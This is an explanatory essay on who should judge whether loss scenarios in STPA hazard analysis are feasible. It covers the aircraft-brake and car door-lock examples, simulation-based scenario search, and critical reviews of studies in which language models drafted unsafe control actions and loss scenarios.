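# Who should decide whether a loss scenario is feasible: engineers or automated tools

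## What a loss scenario is and what it means to call one feasible

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering in which people try to work out, before a system enters service, how it could cause harm. In the traditional methods, analysts examine each component separately, estimate how it could fail and how often, and combine the results into a figure for the whole system. This works better for pumps and valves than for software, which can follow its specification exactly and still cause an accident when the specification is wrong. The Mars Polar Lander is a standard example. No part had broken, but when the spacecraft's legs unfolded, their sensors produced a false signal of contact with the ground, and the software shut down the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface.

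System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a newer method that treats accidents as failures of control, including those in which every part works. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is the usual guide. STPA's last step produces loss scenarios, which are accounts of the causes that could lead the system into a dangerous state. Engineers used to write these by hand. Software now proposes many of them, and someone has to decide which could really happen. Whether engineers must make that decision themselves or may leave part of it to a tool depends a good deal on what "could really happen" means.

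### The four steps, on an aircraft's brakes

Leveson and Thomas teach the method using the example of an airliner's automatic wheel brakes. In step one, the analysts name the losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders will not accept. In this example they include death or injury and damage to the aircraft. The analysts then name the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions, and the designers must have some control over that state. The designers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind, so their hazard is the release of radioactive material, not where the wind carries it. For an aircraft on the ground, one hazard is coming too close to other objects, and a narrower hazard within it is too little deceleration after landing.

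Step two is to draw the control structure, a diagram of the system in which commands run down and feedback runs up. The flight crew is at the top. Below the crew is the brake system control unit, a computer with an automatic braking function called the autobrake, and below that are the hydraulics and the wheels. Every controller, human or software, has a process model, which Thomas (2020), in *Introduction to STPA*, describes as its "beliefs" about the thing it controls. In software, these beliefs are just stored values. The autobrake, for example, stores a value for whether the aircraft has landed, which it sets based on inputs such as switches that detect weight on the wheels.

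In step three, the analysts ask how each command could lead to a hazard. There are four ways: the controller fails to give the command, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon. Whether a command is hazardous depends on the context, so a brake command is necessary after touchdown but dangerous during takeoff. The unsafe control action relevant here is that the autobrake gives no brake command during the landing roll, although the crew has armed it. Leveson and Thomas do not accept the pilots' ability to brake by hand as a reason to remove this entry, because that backup may also be inadequate and STPA is, in their words, a "worst-case analysis method".

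Step four asks for the causes, and the Handbook's authors build their scenario in two stages. The aircraft begins its landing roll and the autobrake withholds braking because its process model still has the aircraft in the air. That would happen if the touchdown signal never arrived. There they stop, with a note that the scenario "needs to be finished", because it does not yet explain why the signal would be missing. The finished version supplies reasons. The wheels may hydroplane, riding on a film of water and turning too slowly. Filtering may delay the wheel speed signal, or a crosswind landing may produce conflicting indications of air and ground. A sensor or a switch may fail. Only that last pair needs a broken part. (Anyone looking the scenario up will find it under "UCA-2", although the table of unsafe control actions lists the same action as UCA-1.)

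The four steps have stayed the same since 2018. *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025), from the MIT STAMP Workshop, a meeting of people who use the method, keeps them and requires analysts to document what each sub-step produces. The way analysts carry out step four is still changing. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal way of writing scenarios, partly to help newcomers who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

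### Two types of scenario

The brake scenario explains why a controller issues a wrong command or none. Another type of scenario explains why a correct command does not have its intended effect. Leveson and Thomas list the causes to look for under each type, and the table shows them alongside instances from the brake example.

| Type of scenario | Where the cause lies | Causes to look for | Instance |
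|---|---|---|---|
| The controller issues an unsafe command, or withholds a needed one | The controller itself | Physical failure, loss of power | The autobrake controller fails during the landing roll |
| | The control algorithm | Faulty implementation, faulty specification, or rules that changes have made inadequate | Processing delays make the brake command late |
| | Input from another controller | An unsafe command from elsewhere in the control structure | Analysts cover this under the other controller's own unsafe control actions |
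| | The process model | Feedback that is wrong, misread, ignored, late or absent from the design | Anti-skid operation brings the wheel speed signal briefly to zero, and the software registers a stopped aircraft |
| The controller issues a correct command, but the system does not carry it out properly | The path from controller to process | A lost, late or garbled command; an actuator that is dead, slow or active without a command | A wiring error keeps the brake command from the actuator |
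| | The controlled process | Missing inputs, outside disturbances, component failures, conflicting commands | The brakes come on, the wheels hydroplane and the aircraft does not slow |

When a signal is missing or wrong, the analysts must trace it through the sensor and the wiring to find the cause. If the analysis also covers security, they ask whether an attacker could deliberately produce each cause.

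Water on the runway can cause scenarios of both types. It can keep the wheels from spinning up, so that the controller withholds the command, and it can make a properly braked wheel slide. These scenarios need separate remedies, since better touchdown detection would help with the withheld command but not with the sliding wheel. This is partly why Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake in step four is to write down bare causes, such as "wheel speed sensor failure", instead of scenarios. A bare cause leaves out how several factors combine. It also gives a reviewer little to judge, because nearly any sensor can fail and the reviewer needs to assess whether the failure, in that context, leads to the hazard.

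### Four meanings of "feasible"

A candidate scenario is one that a person or a tool has proposed but nobody has judged yet. Calling it feasible can mean at least four things, and the brake example can be feasible in one sense but not in another.

In the weakest sense, a loss scenario is feasible if it is consistent with a model. A simple logical model of a landing might have one true-or-false statement for "the aircraft is moving" and another for "the wheels are turning". Unless somebody has written a rule connecting them, the model permits an aircraft that moves while its wheels stand still. A tool searching that model could then propose that the autobrake fails to detect the touchdown because the wheels do not turn, even on dry concrete, with the aircraft's full weight on them and nothing holding them. The scenario is consistent with the model, but friction rules it out, because a free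 and loaded wheel on a moving aircraft has to spin up on a dry surface. *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (Innes, Ireland and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges this limit in its own method, saying that formal modelling generates abstract loss scenarios but "provides no insight into the feasibility" of those scenarios.

Standing water on the runway makes the scenario physically possible, as an accident in Warsaw showed. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed there in heavy rain with a strong tailwind. According to the official report, as transcribed by the University of Bielefeld (1996), the left main wheels touched down nine seconds and about 750 metres after the right ones. The thrust reversers required weight on both main legs. The ground spoilers, panels on the wing that help slow the aircraft, required either that or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides.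 Neither system worked until the left wheels were down, and the wheel brakes took about four seconds more to start working. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died.

The accident at Warsaw closely resembles the textbook scenario but does not match it exactly. The wheel brakes worked only once the wheels reached 80 per cent of a computed reference speed, not on a signal that the aircraft was on the ground. According to a further account from the University of Bielefeld, the wheels did not reach that speed sooner because excess airspeed kept weight off the landing gear and the tyres aquaplaned on the flooded runway. The accident therefore proves the physical part of the scenario, that water can hold a landing aircraft's wheels below the speed its braking logic requires. It does not prove that any particular autobrake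 would respond in the same way, because that depends on the autobrake's logic.

A scenario that physics allows may still lie outside the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which an automated system is meant to work. Suppose an operator restricts a small pilotless aircraft, with the same brake logic, to dry runways. Hydroplaning is still physically possible, but the aircraft should never encounter it, so an analyst might record a dismissal, a decision that the scenario needs no further work. That dismissal is sound only if something reliably keeps the aircraft off wet runways. A limit in the operating manual describes the conditions the designers expected, but actual conditions can change during an approach. At Warsaw the weather office announced a shower at 15:28 and a heavy shower at 15:35, but the Airbus was already down to 278 feet at 15:33:20.

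A scenario must also be credible enough to act on. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an aircraft has three wheel speed sensors and each has a one in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour of flight. If the faults are unrelated, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is (10⁻⁵)³, or 10⁻¹⁵. In Order 8040.4C, which sets out how its own offices manage safety risk, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2023) lets analysts leave aside any effect of a hazard with a probability below 1 × 10⁻¹¹. The triple failure is ten thousand times less likely than that, so it isn't worth analysing further, even though it is possible and inside the domain.

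The multiplication is valid only if the faults are unrelated. A film of water affects all the wheels at once, and it is not rare. The NTSB, the US accident investigation board, examined 11 runway overruns and found that in nine of them, rain and the depth of water on the runway most likely explained the missing braking friction. This evidence is most relevant to the scenario in which the brakes work and the tyres slide, but it also makes it hard to dismiss a flooded runway as a cause of the withheld command.

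Engineers disagree about whether this last test belongs in the analysis. Leveson and Thomas leave it out. They argue that nobody can know how likely a hazardous condition is before there is a detailed design, or even afterwards if the system depends heavily on software. They also report that people on real projects often wrongly dismiss reasonable scenarios as "marginal" or extremely unlikely. In one of their examples, the manufacturer of an aircraft battery had estimated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. They do allow scenarios to be ranked by how serious the resulting loss would be. A guide from VTT, the Finnish research centre, includes a chapter on prioritising results, but as an extension to the four steps.

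The FAA does use likelihood, but with a restriction that partly answers the objection. An analysis based largely on expert judgement, rather than measurement or calculation, may not assign a likelihood below the "Improbable" category, whose lower limit is 1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The cut-off for ignoring an effect is ten times lower, so under these rules analysts cannot dismiss a scenario as too unlikely on expert judgement alone.

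The ordinary word "feasible" covers the middle of this range, meaning that the scenario can occur in the real system under the conditions it will actually meet. Consistency with a model is not enough to show that, and credibility adds a decision about how much risk is worth attention. A computer can check consistency by working through the model. Tests, simulations and accident records provide evidence about physical possibility. Judging whether a scenario falls within the design domain requires knowledge of how people will operate the system and what keeps them within its limits. An organisation has to choose its threshold of credibility. Two reviewers who disagree about a scenario may be answering different questions, and a reader can't tell which question either had in mind from a record that says only "not feasible".

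### Proposing, judging, deciding

Proposing a loss scenario, judging whether it is feasible, and deciding what to do about it are also easy to confuse in practice. Someone might propose that water on the runway could keep the autobrake from detecting a landing. Judging feasibility means determining whether that can happen in this aircraft. The decision that follows might be to change the touchdown logic, forbid landings on flooded runways, or accept the risk.

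The FAA's order has separate steps for identifying hazards, analysing their risk, assessing that risk against set criteria and controlling it. The FAA also states in the order that "Accepting risk is a management decision". A manager must sign to accept the risk before a planned change can go ahead, and the team that did the analysis only informs that decision.

When a fix is expensive, a decision to accept a risk is most easily passed off as a judgment that the scenario is infeasible. Leveson and Thomas describe projects that find safety flaws too late to fix them and then put their effort into arguing that the flaws don't need fixing. The most convenient argument is that the scenario cannot happen, because then there seems to be nothing to decide. A manager who accepts a known risk is named in the record, but if an engineer under pressure records the same risk as infeasible, the file contains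 only what looks like a technical finding, and nobody appears to have accepted the risk.

A tool that proposes scenarios can also end up judging them. If it generates a thousand candidates and shows its user the fifty with the highest scores, it has in practice dismissed the other 950, perhaps for good reasons, but without anyone recording the dismissal. A person who then carefully judges all fifty has had no say over the rest.

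The question of who should decide is mainly about the middle act, judging whether a candidate scenario is feasible. There are three positions on it. The first is that an engineer should judge every scenario, which Innes and colleagues support because they hold that engineers must be responsible for safety decisions. The second is that a tool should settle some scenarios alone, where the question is narrow enough for a computation to answer and the engineers' time is better spent elsewhere. The third is that how the work is arranged matters more than who makes the final decision, because an engineer who sees too many scenarios, too late, with the tool's verdict already attached, may sign off on scenarios that nobody has really judged.

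## Generating candidate scenarios with formal models and simulation

Innes and colleagues want an engineer to judge every loss scenario, but they want software to do more of the work of finding them. In their method, a logical model first produces an abstract scenario, and a driving simulator then helps find physical conditions that would cause it. They demonstrate the method on a car's automatic door lock, an example small enough to follow in full.

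### The door lock

The car must lock its doors while it is moving, so that nobody falls out, and unlock them while it is stationary, so that passengers can escape from a fire, for example. If MV stands for "the car is moving" and DL for "the doors are locked", the requirement is

MV ⇔ DL

where ⇔ means that the two statements are always both true or both false. The control unit has no direct measurement of movement. Sensors send it pulses when the wheels turn, and it locks the doors when pulses arrive and unlocks them when the pulses stop.

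A proof that the unit meets its requirement therefore has to get from movement to locked doors in several steps. Let WT mean that the wheels are turning, WP that there is a pulse signal, and DS that there is a lock signal. The chain is then

MV ⇔ WT ⇔ WP ⇔ DS ⇔ DL

The link WP ⇔ DS is the rule the software must follow. The other three are assumptions about the world outside the software: the wheels turn exactly when the car moves, the sensors send pulses exactly when the wheels turn, and the locks respond correctly to the signal. If all four links hold, so does the requirement. Innes and colleagues check this by computer using extended logic programming, a formal language that distinguishes having evidence against a statement from having no evidence for it. The distinction matters because a lack of proof that the car is moving does not make it safe to unlock the doors.

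Every link in the proof is also a place where it can break. If the pulse signal or the lock signal fails, the cause is an ordinary component failure. The assumption WT ⇔ MV is more interesting because it can be false when every part works. Innes and colleagues keep half of it, that turning wheels mean a moving car, and deny the other half:

(WT ⇒ MV) ∧ ¬(MV ⇒ WT)

The statement "if the car is moving, the wheels are turning" is false in only one case, when the car moves and the wheels do not turn. So the formula leaves the abstract scenario

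¬WT ∧ MV

The rest of the chain then works as designed. Because the wheels aren't turning, there are no pulses and therefore no lock signal, and the doors unlock while the car is moving. Innes and colleagues also replace the safety requirement with a harmful one, that the doors are unlocked whenever the car is moving, and show that the computer can prove it once the assumption about the wheels has changed.

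| Car moving? | Wheels turning? | What the lock does | Everyday example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Locks | Normal driving | Safe |
| No | No | Unlocks | Parked car | Safe |
| Yes | No | Unlocks | Skid with the wheels locked | A door can open on a moving car |
| No | Yes | Locks | Wheels spinning in mud | Passengers cannot get out |

The original assumption excludes the two unsafe rows of this table, and dropping it completely would allow both. Innes and colleagues concentrate on the moving car, so their altered assumption still excludes the state with spinning wheels, although that state leads to the other hazard, passengers shut inside a stationary car. A person chose which half of the assumption to deny, even in the formal part of the method.

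The logic cannot be used to determine whether a moving car's wheels ever stop turning, because its formulas leave out tyres, weight and grip. A simple model of a landing permits stationary wheels on dry concrete for the same reason. The same formulas would also describe a rack railway, where toothed wheels mesh with a toothed rail. The program would therefore derive the same scenario for the train as for the car, although a moving train with stationary wheels is close to impossible on such a railway.

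### From a formula to a skid

Innes and colleagues modelled the physics with CARLA, an open simulator that researchers use to test automated driving. Its vehicles have mass, gears, drag and tyres that grip or slip. They found that simply reading MV as the car's velocity and WT as its wheel speed was too crude to represent how a car behaves, so they explored eight physical factors instead: road surface friction, tyre friction, the car's velocity and acceleration a moment earlier, the torque on the wheels, the wheel speeds, the engine speed, the drag on the body, and the forces at the wheels.

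The violation appeared when the car was moving and the road's coefficient of friction fell from 1.0 to 0.5 or less, that is, when the car was skidding. The simulator produces an animation of the event and a log of the relevant parameters, which an engineer can assess much more easily than the formula ¬WT ∧ MV.

The coefficient of friction below which a wheel stops turning depends on how hard the car brakes, so 0.5 is not a general limit. A rolling wheel can keep rolling even on ice. It locks, or stops turning while the car is still moving, if the brake applies more torque than the road's grip can overcome. Suppose a wheel has a radius of 0.3 metres and carries a load of 4,000 newtons. The most torque the road can apply to it is the coefficient of friction × 4,000 × 0.3, which is 1,200 newton-metres at a coefficient of 1.0 and 600 at 0.5. A brake torque of 800 newton-metres would lock the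 wheel only on the second surface, and a torque of 300 would lock it on neither. An anti-lock system, which releases the brake when a wheel is about to lock, would change the outcome again.

The logical stage is useful because it narrows the search. Testing every combination of eight factors with ten settings each would take 100 million runs, or more than three years at one second per run, and CARLA has many more than eight factors. An analyst who knows that the target is a moving car with stationary wheels knows which factors to vary and which result to look for.

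Innes and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept, and it covers one deliberately simple system. They also translated the logic into the simulator by hand, so people had already put road friction on the list before the search found that it mattered. The example is closely related to a known accident, the 1993 landing at Warsaw. The demonstration therefore shows that the method can reconstruct a kind of scenario already on record, but it gives little evidence yet that the method would find an unfamiliar one.

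The model also ignores delays. Its doors unlock as soon as the wheels stop, whereas a real control unit might wait two seconds and keep the doors locked through most skids. The simulation is good evidence that a moving car's wheels can stop turning, but whether the doors would then unlock depends on the design of the car's control unit.

For later versions, Innes and colleagues suggest storing the missing physical knowledge in an ontology, a structured description of how things relate that software can search. They expect the user and the tool to check each step of the translation together, and consider full automation neither feasible nor desirable.

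### Listing every unsafe command

The door-lock method starts from one doubtful assumption. Alternatively, a computer can list every combination of circumstances, and people can then strike out the harmless ones. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, did this for unsafe control actions, the commands from which loss scenarios later start. He writes each one as four items: the controller, whether it gives or withholds a command, the command, and the context. The context is a combination of values, one for each variable that matters to safety.

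His example is a controller for train doors. The train is either moving or stopped, at a platform or not, and in an emergency or not, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts. The controller can give or withhold the "open" command in each, so there are 16 candidates for that command alone. The computer lists them, and the engineers mark the hazardous ones, such as opening the doors while the train is moving.

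Thomas guarantees that the list contains every hazardous combination, along with many harmless ones. Engineers only have to remove entries, which he calls "a trimming exercise". They use their knowledge of physics and of the system's other engineering properties, which he considers beyond the reach of formal logic. Innes and colleagues divide the work between computer and engineer at the same point, but for a different step of the analysis.

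The guarantee only covers the variables and values that someone has supplied. When Thomas considers the danger of *not* opening the doors, he adds a fourth variable, whether a person is standing in the doorway. For a train stopped at a platform with no emergency, withholding the command is hazardous only if someone is in the doorway. Without the fourth variable, the computer would have produced a single entry for both situations, and an engineer could reasonably have removed it.

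The same formal structure lets a computer find contradictions. If giving a command and withholding it are both hazardous in the same context, no software rule can be safe there. A fire on a moving train could be such a case, since open doors might let passengers fall out and closed doors might trap them. People have to resolve the conflicts that the computer finds. Thomas assumes in the table that passengers can escape into the next carriage. That is a judgment about what is feasible, because the connecting door could be jammed or the next carriage full of smoke.

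These lists grow quickly. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016), in *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach*, built tools that generate software tests from an analysis of this type. They tried the tools on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance behind the one in front, using two Lego robots as the cars. Three variables with five values each gave 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations for every command. They cut these to 25 with pairwise coverage, a software-testing technique in which every pair of values appears together at least once.

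Pairwise coverage works well when a problem depends on two conditions. If it depends on a particular combination of all three, there is only a one in five chance that the combination is among the 25. The other 100 never reach a person, although nobody has judged any of them to be harmless. From the combinations that remained, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner themselves identified 32 unsafe ones. (They call these "unsafe scenarios", but each is an unsafe control action with its context spelled out, not an account of causes.)

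Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's tools turned the 32 findings into formal requirements. A model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach, confirmed in 0.29 seconds that the controller model satisfied all of them. The researchers explain that it found no violation because they had built the model from those same requirements. The check helps catch mistakes in translation, but it provides no evidence about real cars or even the robots.

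The tools also generated between 24 and 249 test cases, depending on the search method. Even the set of 24 counted as covering all 32 requirements, although it exercised only 17 of the model's 32 state transitions. This is partly because the software links a requirement to a transition by counting the words they share and applying a threshold that the user sets. Full coverage in this sense means that every requirement has a matching test, but the tests may still miss the dangerous situations.

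### From commands to causes

A list of unsafe commands does not explain why a controller would issue one, which is the purpose of a loss scenario. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, extends the fixed format to the causes. For every unsafe control action, an analyst or a program fills in four templates. For a door lock that fails to lock while the car is moving, they would be:

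- The pulses correctly indicate movement, but the control unit sends no lock signal.
- The car is moving, but the pulses do not indicate it.
- The control unit sends the lock signal, but the locks do not receive it.
- The locks receive the signal, but the doors stay unlocked.

The skid and a broken wheel sensor are both cases of missing pulses. The templates also cover a kind of scenario that the proof misses. Innes and colleagues derive their scenarios by denying assumptions about the world outside the software, and they take for granted that the software follows its own rule. A programming error that makes the control unit ignore good pulses would fit Thomas's template for that unit, but it could not be derived by denying their three assumptions.

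The templates make it easy to see that an analysis has left out a whole category, but they do not supply the causes within it. In another presentation, *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas gives two ways to find those causes, both of which rely on someone who can recognise a plausible answer. The simple way is to ask people who know the system why the controller would behave like that, and he reports that the experts on one real project answered in under 15 minutes. The more rigorous way uses a generic diagram of a controller to prompt questions about its responsibilities, control algorithm, process model and operating modes, and about how it interprets its inputs.

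Thomas lists 14 projects, in fields from nuclear power to software, and reports that in every application the method found critical scenarios that people had previously overlooked. This is his own assessment of a method he invented, and it does not cover how many of the candidate scenarios later proved impossible. He also says that the method takes longer to teach and that he does not know whether it takes longer to carry out.

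Simulation can help with the causes too. Pat Canny gave an example in a talk at MIT in March 2026, *Leveraging Simulation and Automation for STPA* (Canny, 2026). He works for MathWorks, which sells modelling and simulation software, and he told the audience that the company was a tool vendor without expertise in STPA. His example was a fictional helicopter with a "level cruise mode" that limits how quickly the rotor controls can move, for a smoother ride. The pilot permits the mode in level flight, and it starts after a five-second delay. Looking at a diagram of this logic, Canny asked what would happen if a gust of wind arrived during the delay. He added a gust to the simulation, and the helicopter became hard to handle, which was the hazard in his example.

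The simulation confirmed an idea that had come from a person reading a diagram. The software makes the test repeatable, since engineers can store the gust as a test case, link it to the hazard analysis, and run it again whenever the design changes. This helps engineers keep track of known scenarios, but a person still has to think of each one first.

### How realistic people find simulated scenarios

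Researchers have asked people to rate scenarios from driving simulators, usually by showing them videos. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026, *From Particles to Perils*) wrote a program that places 20 cars, bicycles and pedestrians around an automated car in the CARLA simulator and searches for scenarios in which the automated car crashes, leaves its lane, runs a red light or gets stuck. When the Apollo driving system controlled the car, 18 to 30 per cent of the runs ended in one of these violations, depending on the map. The researchers then chose 12 videos at random and asked 30 experienced drivers to rate how realistically the surrounding vehicles moved, on a five-point scale. The median rating was above neutral for every video, but the mean was below neutral for one.

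One video in 12 is about 8 per cent, but with such a small sample the true share could be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 38 per cent. The drivers' comments also show how hard it is to judge realism from a video. One driver wrote of a collision between two cars changing lanes at the same time, "I don't think this would happen in the real world". Drivers do sometimes move into the same gap at once, so the comment may reflect how rarely people see such a crash rather than whether it can happen.

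*Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) includes a comparison with real movements, which makes its ratings easier to interpret. For each situation, participants saw one version with CARLA's standard controller, one from the new generator, and one that followed recorded real-world paths. The researchers excluded seven of the 51 participants for inattentive or biased answers. The remaining 44 gave the generated videos average scores of 3.96 to 4.08 out of 5, close to their scores for the real movements. This is good evidence that the generated encounters look natural. It does not establish that they could cause the accident an engineer is worried about, because participants rated the visible motion and had no reason to consider sensors, software or road surfaces.

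*Text2Scenario* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to turn written descriptions into CARLA scenarios. Fifteen students of automotive engineering and transport rated 23 of its 368 scenarios from 0 to 1, with averages of 0.97 for matching the description and 0.95 for sensible driving. The most informative result for hazard analysis is one of the lower scores, for a scenario meant to show a car losing control on a wet road. The simulation showed the water poorly and left out the road's coefficient of friction, so the loss of control looked unrealistic. The raters were right about the video, but an engineer who judged the scenario from the animation alone could easily have dismissed it, even though cars do lose control on wet roads.

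(*Text2Scenario* also reports a measure called "feasibility", but it records whether a scenario file runs without an error. A file can run perfectly and show something impossible.)

Automatic measures of realism have a related weakness. According to the survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), many studies compare the speeds, accelerations or times to collision in generated scenarios with those in recorded traffic. This is reasonable for ordinary driving, but accidents are unusual, so a filter that keeps only scenarios resembling the recordings is likely to remove some of the events a hazard analysis is meant to find.

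Scenario generators that learn from data make the judgment harder in another way. Experts can read the rules and limits in a hand-written scenario model, but *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that they can see little of how a learned model produces its output. It also argues that the usual criteria do not adequately test whether a vehicle could physically follow the generated path.

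### Two kinds of simulator error

A simulator can show events that cannot happen in reality and miss events that can. Both errors come from the difference between simulated and real behaviour, which researchers call the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) surveys this gap.

Impossible events can come from the search, the settings or the software that connects the parts. Liang and colleagues found that an extreme setting in their search program made its candidates converge on one pattern and produced unrealistic stacking. If an analyst sets friction to 0.2 on a road that is supposed to be dry, the simulated car will skid because the input is wrong. In the tests of *Text2Scenario*, Apollo ran out of time in 49 of the 368 scenarios and a rival system, Autoware, in 19. The researchers attributed the difference to the software that linked Apollo to CARLA.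 It could lose its connection and cause delays or even collisions, which an engineer who saw only the crash might have blamed on Apollo's driving.

One way to remove such false alarms is to repeat the test in other simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as valid if it occurs in all three of the simulators used, and as invalid if it occurs in only some of them. This is a sensible check for faults peculiar to one simulator, but it depends on the simulators having equivalent capabilities, as the paper's definition requires. If only one of them modelled standing water, a skid on a flooded road would appear in that simulator alone, and the rule would reject it even though the other two could not have reproduced it. The rule can also accept an impossible skid if all three simulators share a mistaken model of tyres.

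A missing scenario is harder to detect because it leaves nothing to examine. If Innes and colleagues had kept road and tyre friction at their dry-road values, their search might have found no violation, and the result would have looked the same as one from a car whose wheels can never stop turning while it moves. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that CARLA cannot fully reproduce the noise in real sensors or the rarest situations on real roads.

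Even a simulator with perfect physics can miss a scenario because nobody can run every case. If a scenario occurs in a fraction *p* of randomly chosen runs, the chance of not seeing it in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 400 runs, the number Liang and colleagues used for each set-up, there is still a 5 per cent chance of missing a scenario that occurs about once in 130 runs (*p* ≈ 0.0075). For a scenario that occurs once in a million runs, reducing the chance of missing it to 5 per cent would take about three million runs. The calculation also assumes that the runs reflect the conditions the system will meet in use. A directed search can find failures much faster than random runs, but if it finds none, this formula can't be used to set an upper limit on how common they are.

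If a skid appears in a simulator, a test driver can check that specific result on a wet track. But the absence of a skid supports dismissing the scenario only if the simulator included the physical effects that could cause one and the search covered the conditions in which those effects occur.

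## Generating candidate scenarios with language models

Thomas's templates show where a cause is missing, but a person still has to supply it. A language model can supply one in seconds for any system that someone can describe in words, without a logical model or a simulator. However, it may produce a scenario that makes no sense or leave one out, which a program that lists every combination of its variables cannot do. Only experiments can show how much of a language model's output is valid, and the published figures range from 19 to 98 per cent.

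### The usual procedure

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement. Engineers do the first two steps themselves, naming the losses and hazards and drawing the control structure. They give the model this material, a short definition of an unsafe control action and some examples, and ask for a fixed number of new ones. They remove the wrong ones and add their own, then repeat the process for loss scenarios.

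The main attraction of language models is that they draft scenarios quickly. A command can be unsafe in four ways, and each unsafe control action can have four kinds of loss scenario, so a small system with 20 commands could need 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. Fraunhofer IIS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* describes the usual expert workshops and repeated reviews as a possible bottleneck. A model does most of the drafting, but an engineer would still have to judge every scenario, which would take almost 27 hours at five minutes each.

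Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, asked ChatGPT a yes-or-no question about each command, such as whether a controller that switches on a water heater too early could cause water hotter than 90°C to flow out. The answer includes a possible cause and a first verdict on whether it can happen, so scenarios are proposed and judged in the same step.

### What "64 per cent useful" meant

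Diemert and Weber's study is the source of the often-quoted figure that 64 per cent of ChatGPT's responses were useful. They described three water heaters of increasing complexity to the January 2023 version, which ran on GPT-3, and asked it 78 questions. Both were experienced users of STPA, and they marked every word of the answers as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect.

The 64 per cent is the share of responses (50 out of 78) that contained any correct and useful text. Only 35 per cent of the words were correct and useful, and 59 per cent of the responses contained an error, so many responses must have contained both useful text and an error. In one, ChatGPT correctly answered that opening the inflow valve too early would not overheat the water, but added that the valve does not affect the temperature of the water flowing out. This is wrong because incoming water can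 cool the tank.

The share of incorrect words rose from 11 per cent for the simplest heater to 17 per cent for the next and 36 per cent for the most complex, which was still a very simple machine. Diemert and Weber also noticed that ChatGPT seemed to use "no" and "unlikely" interchangeably, so an engineer who relied on its answers could mistake an unlikely scenario for an infeasible one.

They thought their figures might understate the tool's value, since checking a wrong explanation often led them to an insight of their own. That benefit depends on a reader who can tell that the explanation is wrong.

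Two studies from 2024 used later versions of ChatGPT. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that in Charalampidou and colleagues' study, experts needed to correct about half of the unsafe control actions GPT-4 wrote. Raeisdanaei and colleagues suggest this was partly because each prompt covered a single command, so the model never received a description of the whole system.

Thomas (2024) got worse results in *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*. He uploaded the *STPA Handbook* and asked for the losses and hazards of a communications satellite. The first answers listed faults in components, such as a malfunction in the thermal control system, although a hazard in STPA is a state of the whole satellite. After two hours and 22 prompts, he had two acceptable hazards. Thomas estimates that a beginner would need 20 to 30 minutes to learn this part of the method and 10 to 20 minutes to do it.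 His test covered one system and he deliberately used simple prompts, so it doesn't show what a carefully designed tool could have done. His most lasting concern is that most of the incorrect results would look reasonable to reviewers without training in STPA.

### Raters who accepted a satellite as part of a brake

Raeisdanaei and colleagues reported much better results in March 2025. They gave GPT-4o the diagram of the aircraft wheel brakes from the Handbook, along with lists of losses and hazards. It wrote 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Annotators familiar with STPA then rated them, using nearly the same three labels as Diemert and Weber.

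| Rating | Unsafe control actions | Loss scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and useful | 39 | 49 |
| Correct but useless | 6 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 5 | 0 |

The 98 per cent result for loss scenarios is surprising because finding causes is usually the harder step. The list of hazards partly explains it. Four of the eight hazards concerned aircraft, but the researchers took the others from examples of different systems in the same chapter of the Handbook. These included a satellite that cannot collect scientific data, a drone that does not complete its surveillance mission, and a nuclear power plant that releases dangerous materials.

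Of the 50 loss scenarios, 22 were about these unrelated hazards. One was "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection". The raters marked all 22 as correct and useful, although the paper defines an incorrect scenario as one that does not pertain to the system or its environment, or that reflects a hallucination. By that definition the 22 are incorrect, which leaves at most 27 good scenarios, or 54 per cent.

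Raeisdanaei and colleagues noticed the anomaly and defend the ratings, pointing out that STPA allows a loss scenario to lead directly to a hazard without an unsafe control action. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection. A scenario in which the brakes work but the aircraft slides on a wet runway involves no unsafe control action and still concerns the aircraft, whereas a satellite's radio link plays no part in stopping an aircraft.

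The unsafe control actions were all about the wheel brakes, and none used the nuclear hazard. The required format is a simpler explanation for this than the one Raeisdanaei and colleagues give, that the model understood the system well enough to choose the right hazards. An unsafe control action has to name a command from the diagram, and the diagram contained only brake commands. Loss scenarios did not have to name a command, and in those the same model, given the same diagram, wrote about satellites.

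The scenarios about aircraft may not be much better. The paper prints the first five loss scenarios, and four of them have an aircraft hazard. Their causes are a malfunctioning autopilot, a structural wing failure, a "taxiing system error" and a failed ground proximity system. None of the four mentions the wheel brakes, and each gives only a cause. For example, the scenario with the "taxiing system error" doesn't explain what the error is or how it leads the aircraft off the taxiway.

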